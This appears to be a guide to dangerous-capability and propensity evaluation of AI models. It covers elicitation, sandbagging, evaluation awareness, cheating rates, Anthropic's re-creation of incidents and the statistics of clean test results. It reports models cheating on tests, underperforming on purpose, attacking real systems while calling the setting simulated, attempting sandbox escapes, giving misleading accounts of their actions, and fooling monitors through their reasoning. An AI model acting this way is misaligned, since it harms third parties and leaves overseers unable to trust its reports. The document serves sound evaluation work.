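A model scores zero whether it refuses a task or fails at it, so a tester who leaves the safeguards on may record that a model cannot help with a cyberattack when it only refused. METR puts ethical refusals in the same category as software bugs because a small amount of further training would probably remove the refusals. Someone who steals the model could do that training, and a determined customer may find a prompt that the model does not refuse.

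This is why testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. The EU's code of practice calls for evaluation teams to have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also calls for enough engineering support to find refusals and bugs that artificially lower scores, and suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. However, the developer has to build or keep the extra version and protect it from theft, and a run without safeguards can do more damage if it goes wrong.

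The resulting score does not measure how well the safeguards work, so it does not replace a test of the finished product. Removing refusals may also leave other causes of poor performance in place. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists several that could remain in a helpful-only model, including a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, a habit of imitating human answers, and deliberate underperformance.

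### Further training

Training a model on the dangerous task goes further than removing its refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. OpenAI trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and another on hacking challenges where the goal is to find hidden text. Both versions did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger level in biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

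The test makes sense for a model that OpenAI could never take back. The company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the training used OpenAI's own advanced software, which few attackers could match.

There is also direct evidence that training finds abilities that prompting misses. *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the 2025 ICML machine learning conference, describes models in which researchers had hidden abilities that a password would reveal. Because the researchers knew what was hidden, they could check which techniques found it. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only further training recovered the abilities of the model with the most resistant kind of password lock.

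Further training is expensive and requires access to the weights. Its results are also harder to interpret, because the training may have surfaced an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that these two cases can look identical at the start, because the model's score before the further training is the same in both. The difference matters for risk because an attacker with little data and computing power may be able to surface an existing ability, while teaching a new one generally takes more of both. Reporting only the final score hides this difference, so it helps to also report how much data and computing power the improvement took.

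Training a model to copy human demonstrations can also hold it back, because it may drop strategies that suit it better. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can demonstrate an attack that no human has thought of.

### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

With so many things to adjust, a tester can easily keep adjusting them until the score looks impressive. If they try thirty prompts on the same fifty tasks and report the best one, some of that prompt's advantage will be luck and will disappear on new tasks.

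The 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, sets out a procedure to prevent this:

1. Set aside two to five tasks for looking at the model's behaviour by hand. Compare early results with published scores, because a provider may be running a degraded copy of the model.
2. Use 70–80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings.
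3. Record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including settings that were tried and dropped. Record also whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them.
4. Run the final version on the remaining 20–30%, which nobody has looked at during tuning.
5. Read transcripts, especially of failed runs, for refusals, misread instructions, formatting errors and faults in the test software. Automatic scanners can help, if people check a sample of their output.

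The percentages are only a starting point, and the network notes that the number of tuning tasks usually matters more than their share. Splitting a small suite can leave too few tasks for a stable final score. AISI's hacking suite in the McFadyen experiment has 71 tasks, so a final test set of 20–30% would contain 14 to 21, and one lucky success would move the score by five to seven percentage points.

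METR's guidelines sort the failures that turn up in testing into three types. "Spurious" failures, such as refusals and crashes, have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. METR recommends that testers fix spurious failures even in the final run, or count those runs as successes. This errs on the side of overstating ability, which is reasonable when testing for danger but would be odd when comparing products.

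METR also lists warning signs. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final ones suggests overfitting, meaning the set-up suits the tuning tasks and little else. Failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If the score drops after the tester excludes or repeats some runs, someone may be trying to make the model look safer.

### When to stop

Testers can stop when more effort brings little improvement, but they need to define "little". McFadyen and colleagues treat a performance curve as nearly flat when ten times more tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the hacking suite were still improving at the largest budgets tried, so even these generous tests gave only lower bounds on the models' abilities. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", found by checking whether extra computing still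 lets a model solve harder tasks.

Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when each attempt has a small budget, because few succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for modelling a criminal who wants a profit. A government after one particular target might pay far more, so testers should not treat the model's performance at that budget as its limit.

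For the rest of elicitation, METR suggests fixing every spurious failure and then the most common other failures. Testers may stop after fixing the five biggest causes of failure if new causes keep appearing. METR describes these guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

Diminishing gains show only that the testers have run out of improvements with their own methods, so they also have to ask whether an attacker could do better. Under the EU code, companies must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the threat model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* treats this as a comparison of labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to try, and it can read the same published research. The comparison is much harder to make with a hostile state, because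 its abilities are secret.

Testers should also leave a margin for later improvement. Scaffolds get better and tokens get cheaper, so a budget that only a wealthy attacker can afford today may soon be within reach of many. METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and that their margin is large enough. Ideally, a second team then tries to prove them wrong. In its review of GPT-5, METR also assessed the risk from further incremental development of similar models. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed, METR estimated its time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that it was a low-risk incremental improvement.

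Barnett and Thiergart think there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance, so no stopping rule gives a true upper bound. New training, a new scaffold or a new way of using the model could always improve its performance. A model might even learn the missing part of a dangerous skill from material it reads while working.

The usual reply is that decisions rarely need a true upper bound. A company deciding whether to sell access to a model needs to know what likely attackers could get it to do. "A skilled team with a helpful-only version and 50 million tokens per attempt could not do this" is a useful claim, as long as the company repeats the test when methods improve and can still withdraw the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this argument for misuse.

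The reply is weaker for models whose weights are published, because no test team can match years of work by the entire research community. As with unlisted threats, the reply is weakest for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

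## Checking whether the model knows it is being tested, holds back or cheats

Elicitation assumes that the model is trying, and a high score is informative only if the model did the task the tester intended. Neither is guaranteed with current models. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

These problems bias results in different directions. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, mostly affects propensity evaluations. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, it looks safer than it is. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes a model look less able than it is in capability evaluations. Cheating usually makes it look more able than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a shortcut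 the task should not permit.

For someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, evaluation awareness and sandbagging are usually worse than cheating because they can hide risk, while cheating makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Cheating is the worse problem when a high score is reassuring, for example when a company wants to rely on the model for safety research. Runs in which the model cheats are also good evidence of how it tends to behave, so evaluators should record them even if they exclude them from the capability score.

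### How often models recognise a test

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement from 2025. Researchers from MATS, an AI safety training programme, and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, asked nine models to sort 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests.

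Asking models whether they are being tested suggests the idea to them, so this study measured whether they can recognise a test, not whether they think of it unprompted. To measure unprompted recognition, evaluators search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, for remarks about being tested. This method misses any recognition that the model does not write down.

A model can be aware that it is being tested much more often than it says so in writing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which found written awareness in 0.8% of cases and unwritten awareness, detected from the model's internal activity, in 6.5%. Another Anthropic tool, which translates internal activity into ordinary sentences, showed signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time. Because the tools differ, the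 6.5% and 16% figures aren't directly comparable.

Models seem to be getting more aware that they are being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), which found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, offers the explanation that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, made-up data, and obstacles that seem deliberately placed. Newer models may therefore recognize tests that earlier models took to be real.

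OpenAI also uses a broader term, metagaming, for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario it was given. Such reasoning increased during training meant to improve capabilities, and OpenAI warns that it may not stay readable in the chain of thought. If a model writes fewer remarks about being tested, it could therefore be less aware of the test or just writing about it less.

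Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 for the model's system card, and gave evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. Ivanov cites the system card in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether noticing a test changes a model's behaviour by editing the reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model, and letting it continue. The rate of covert actions (roughly, misbehaviour that the model conceals) rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Because removing and inserting the remarks had opposite effects, the results are fairly strong evidence that awareness of being tested made o3 behave better.

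Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal patterns linked to test recognition instead of editing text. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

A more recent study found the opposite. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models treated warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

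The likely explanation is that the models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. A model that thinks an attacker planted the warning has a reason to ignore it.

Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately match real ones and that six models is a small sample. Even so, the study undermines the common assumption that awareness always makes models look safer, so an evaluator can't correct for awareness by marking every good result down by a fixed amount. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help rank models even though it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour for each.

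### Anthropic's re-creation of an incident

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during hacking tests. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, a configuration error had left Claude Mythos 5 connected to the internet, and the model published malicious software while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic then built simulations of the situation to see whether newer models would do the same.

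The main scenario was a hidden-text challenge that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor ran a simulated internet and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action by the model, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. A second scenario used coding and data tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

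| Model | Severe harm in the hacking scenario | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, which is true. But in the hacking scenario they did no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7, and Opus 4.7 was responsible for a real incident of its own. Most of the improvement there comes from comparing them with one unusually bad model. The sandbox results are better evidence of progress. (Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, although its own chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher.)

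In every harmful run, the model reasoned that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but described the people or companies it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that the setting was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to do harm when they did.

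The models were right that the setting was simulated, which makes their behavior hard to interpret. They may have recognized that nobody could get hurt, like a person robbing a bank in a video game. A language model wrote the messages from the supposed humans, and the messages may have read that way. If so, the 33% figure is weak evidence of what Mythos 5.1 would do on the real internet. Alternatively, the models may have faced an impossible task and found a convenient excuse to go on. Mythos 5 had written much the same thing in the real incident, when it was false, so an evaluator can't tell from the words alone which explanation is correct.

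The rates are uncertain for other reasons too. The auditor adapts its approach to bring out misbehaviour, which probably gives higher rates than a fixed test would. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users give models impossible tasks with unclear permissions.

Experiments on the transcript of the real incident help somewhat. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

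When a line in the prompt stated that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 no longer uploaded the software by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. Its talk of simulation therefore looks at least partly like an excuse. Anthropic did not run the same experiments on the re-created scenarios, so it is unclear whether this is also true of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

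The results of a third scenario, which copied parts of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, are easier to interpret. None of the released Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore detect a model that will attack, which makes the other models' zero rates more meaningful, although those models could still have recognised the test.

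### Deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, gets the same low score as a weak one. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes two possible causes that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers. A person could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or the model could choose to do so, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found examples of sandbagging, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

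Evaluators can look for inconsistent scores, such as a model failing easy tasks but passing harder ones, or a new model doing worse than its predecessor. These are weak signs of sandbagging, since a small drop, for example, could equally come from chance or from a change in what the model refuses. When GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did slightly worse on some biology tests, thezvi wondered whether they were sandbagging, but admitted that this suspicion came more from a general worry than from the scores.

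Further training is a stronger check, and in *The Elicitation Game* it recovered hidden abilities that prompting had missed. But the researchers knew which abilities were hidden. An evaluator testing a new model doesn't, so a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that nothing is hidden. A fair trial of any detection method would use auditors who don't know which models are holding back, and it would count false alarms as well as correct detections.

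### How often models cheat

AISI looked for cheating in its own hacking tests, where a model must find hidden text within a defined scope. An AI monitor read each run's reasoning and actions and flagged anything out of scope or forbidden. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also used cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much the monitor missed, but still treats the results as lower bounds.

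The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts by all five models, in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about three percentage points either way. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance, but the gap between the first and the last is probably real. The institute, AISI, found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and suspects that training methods matter more.

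These are attempts, and most of them need not affect a score. People at AISI also read transcripts from every capability evaluation it publishes, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has raised a reported result. But they can't rule out cheating that they missed. Cheating can also ruin an evaluation when reviewers do catch it. AISI gives METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as an example where cheating significantly affected the results.

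Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Some of this improvement could come from models recognising the test, which they seem to be doing more often, and a cheating rate alone can't rule that out.

### Realistic tasks and paired versions

The most direct response to evaluation awareness is to make tests look more like real use. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. For tasks with tools, a second model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the original code and a record of what the tools returned. A mistake in the imitation can still reveal that the conversation is a test. Connecting real tools would avoid such mistakes, but the model could then do real damage.

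Developers also build tests from past failures. OpenAI did this after problems with a model that worked over long periods, and found that improving the model's performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. A realistic test needs this kind of evidence, because seeming realistic to its designer isn't enough.

An evaluator can investigate what a model is responding to by changing one thing in a test, running both versions many times and comparing the results. Anthropic did this with the transcript in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. In replays of the original, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and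 a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, but it was wrong about whether it had permission.

The timing of a cue also matters. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A test that puts the reminder right before a chance to exceed that scope could therefore make a model look much more obedient than it would be in a long job.

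A weakness of replays is that the earlier misbehaviour is still in the transcript. The model may continue misbehaving partly because it has already gone so far. If the transcript comes from another model, it may be continuing misbehaviour it would never have started itself. Anthropic therefore also ran its re-created scenarios from the beginning.

### Reading transcripts

Nobody can read every transcript, so Anthropic used a low-compute scan to search about 481 million of them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. An earlier search of about 141,000 had missed a set of transcripts, including one with a fourth incident.

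What an automated monitor flags can depend on whether it sees the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the setting was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. With another model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm it caused. It therefore makes sense to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

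AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in the chain of thought. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Asking models afterwards was no more reliable, since they did not consistently admit to what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may be genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation to attack the real company. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it did not have permission. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when assured that no operator would read the reply.

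*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports false tool outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts reviewed from the Hugging Face incident. Reviewers should therefore compare transcripts with logs that the tested model cannot change.

### Examining the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity can contain information that doesn't appear in its text. To build a detector, or probe, researchers collect pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they look like a test or real use, and find a pattern of activity that distinguishes them. They can then look for that pattern in new runs. Because a pattern can be present without affecting what the model does, they can also suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

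Anthropic used two newer tools to examine the incidents. One describes the model's internal activity in a paragraph of ordinary language, but the description can contain false details. The other only scores single words, by how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before each word. Anthropic treats agreement between the two as meaningful evidence. In the Mythos 5 case, they gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state.

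Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For now, the internal methods are more useful for raising doubts about a clean result than for resolving them.

### Access for outside evaluators

An evaluator who can only send a model prompts and read its replies cannot run several of these checks. Editing the model's reasoning requires control over it, further training requires some form of access to the weights, and probes require access to internal activity. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

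Apollo Research asks for all of this, as well as model versions with fewer safeguards. It wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own testers, including the ability to suppress test recognition if the developer did so in its own evaluations. It suggests using isolated, protected environments to keep the developer's secrets safe.

Apollo would itself use the deeper access it is asking for. It goes somewhat too far in claiming that, without this access, evaluators must assume that a model's awareness of being tested materially affects every result. In OpenAI's study of warnings, the test scores still helped to rank the models. Apollo's argument is strongest for claims that a model is not deceptive, because a deceptive model would also behave well in a test.

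Outside evaluators gained more access in 2026, though it was still limited. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, to investigate Anthropic's incidents. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these organisations can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity.

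Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential material, including evidence behind their conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can say so and explain how that limits their conclusions. In thezvi's view, this is a welcome step by credible evaluators but falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

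## Working out how much a clean result proves

Suppose a model passes all of those checks. It tried, it didn't cheat, it behaved as it would in real use, and it did nothing harmful in 1,000 runs. Its true rate of harmful behaviour could still be above zero. How high the rate could be depends on the number of runs and how much they have in common.

### The upper limit after zero failures

Call the true failure rate p. A single run is clean with probability 1 − p, so if the runs are independent, all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke, by setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

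p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good above about 30 runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound of this kind from 1934.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
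| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |

After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 30,000 failures over ten million uses. This is an upper limit, and the true rate might be zero. A model that fails 0.3% of the time would still get through 1,000 runs cleanly about one time in twenty, which is why the confidence is 95%. An evaluator who wants 99% confidence has to divide 4.6 by the number of runs, instead of 3.

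The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If a monitor catches only half of them, the limit doubles. Restarting the count from zero after trying to fix a failure can also mislead, because if the fix didn't work, the developer has a second chance of getting a clean result by luck.

### Why failures cluster

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July review of 141,006 runs, which found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. If every run had carried the same risk, a set of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including even one such run. A 95% chance of seeing one would have required about 70,000 runs.

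Four of the six runs were of the same task, and all four hit the same company. Counting those four as one event cuts the 4% to about 2%.

The choice of which runs to count matters even more. The 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched later included seven harmful runs in total, or one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so this kind of failure was hardly possible in them.

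Harmful runs were nearly 2,000 times as common in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as in Anthropic's July review. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and the other was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models had no harmful runs, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model with a failure rate of 28% could still produce nine clean runs, so this is very weak evidence that those five models are any safer.

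Failures cluster because they need several conditions at once. Here, failure required an open internet connection, a task that was hard or impossible to solve as intended, and an agent disposed to keep going anyway. When all three are present, failure can be the normal outcome, as it was for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's re-creation of its worst incident. A failure that looks extremely rare on average may therefore be very common in a setting that the test hardly covered.

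Runs can also influence each other. One agent in the AISI test left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The formula for independent runs doesn't apply in that case.

So repeating the same tasks soon stops adding much evidence about other tasks. If 1,000 clean runs consist of ten tasks repeated 100 times each, they are good evidence about those ten tasks. But they may be worth little more than ten clean runs as evidence about an eleventh task, and ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to consider the diversity of test items as well as their number.

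### Margins of error

When a model passes some tasks and fails others, the usual 95% margin of error for its score s (as a fraction) on n tasks is 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 50% on 100 tasks, that is about ±10 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be from 40% to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. If two models score about 50% on separate sets of 100 tasks, the margin on the difference between them is about ±14 points, so a ten-point lead could easily be luck. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually narrows this margin.

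The usual formula for the margin of error doesn't work for clean results. With zero failures in 100 tasks, it gives a margin of ±0, as if the evaluator had proved that failure was impossible. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Related tasks widen the margin of error. Suppose 100 questions cover ten passages, with ten questions on each. A model that misreads a passage may get all ten questions about it wrong. If the model always got every question on a passage right or every one wrong, the evaluator would in effect have only ten observations, and the margin would be ±31 points instead of ±10. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same passage, it would be about ±19.

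Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to correct for related questions with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. For each pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each score and multiplies the two differences. The products are mostly positive when a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, and adding them to the usual calculation widens the margin of error. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, this correction is unreliable on small tests.

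Repeated runs of one question form a group in the same way. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore resamples whole questions with all their runs. Treating each run as a separate observation would make the margin of error too small.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on each try. In ten independent tries, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.1^10, or nearly 100%. The chance that it succeeds all ten times is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

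For danger, the first number usually matters more. An attacker who can retry easily and see whether an attack worked needs only one success, and a 1% chance per try becomes a 95% chance of at least one success over 300 tries. This doesn't apply to an attacker who gets caught after the first failure. For reliability, the second number matters, because a company that lets an agent make payments cares about any that go wrong. Avoiding harmful behaviour is also a reliability problem, since the model has to avoid it every time.

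The arithmetic depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. If a model always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, it scores 90% whether each task is run once or several times. Only repeated runs can distinguish this model from one that occasionally fails on any task.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models in this way on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently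 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models.

Since the best models solved every family at least once, their failures were mostly slips rather than missing abilities. Of all wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. The test probably overstates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Google reports in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that models improved significantly on the test over the previous six months.

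Dangerous tasks often have several steps, so how much a clean record proves also depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 test in which Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four steps of a task. If the steps are equally hard, applying the zero-failure formula to these forty runs gives an upper limit of 8.8% on the success rate at each step, at 97.5% confidence.

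If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record guarantees a chance below 1% for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that an agent does no better from a position it reached itself than from one the testers prepared, which the test did not check.

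### Searching for rare failures

Rare failures can take a long time to turn up in ordinary runs, so evaluators also use adversarial search to look for them directly. A person or program repeatedly changes a prompt, keeping the changes that bring the model closer to the harmful behaviour, or trains the model itself towards that behaviour. One success proves that the failure is possible.

Searching for a prompt that triggers a failure doesn't show how often the failure would happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that the search may find a failure that depends on a prompt too odd to come up in practice, or miss a failure because it altered the wrong part of the input or got stuck on a poor solution. How much an odd prompt matters depends on the threat model, since an attacker can run the same search and find a prompt that an ordinary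 user would never type.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a milder approach that starts from a normal test. Every prompt gets a few runs, and the remaining budget goes to the clean prompts that seem most likely to hide a failure.

Some researchers want a failure rate as well as an example of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the rate for a given prompt by making an unsafe version of the model, sampling its answers, and reweighting them. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the real model gives it one time in a million. Each harmful answer in the sample then counts as 1/500,000 of a failure (one in a million divided by one half), and the average over all the samples is one in a million. This takes far fewer samples than the millions that plain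 testing would need.

This works only if the unsafe version fails in the ways the real model would. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) stresses finding the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to give. If the unsafe version rarely produces those, the estimate will usually be too low. Deliberately causing many severe failures may also be dangerous, even in a test, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes.

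### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A prompt that produces no harm on one try may still produce it one time in a hundred. Jones and colleagues measure this chance, the elicitation probability, for each prompt in a test set. The highest values matter most, because a large deployment will include prompts more likely to produce harm than any in the test.

To predict how much worse, they first convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q). Then they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity. Finally, they extend the line to forecast the worst among 100,000 prompts from the worst among 1,000. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. It holds if the tail has a particular shape, called Gumbel.

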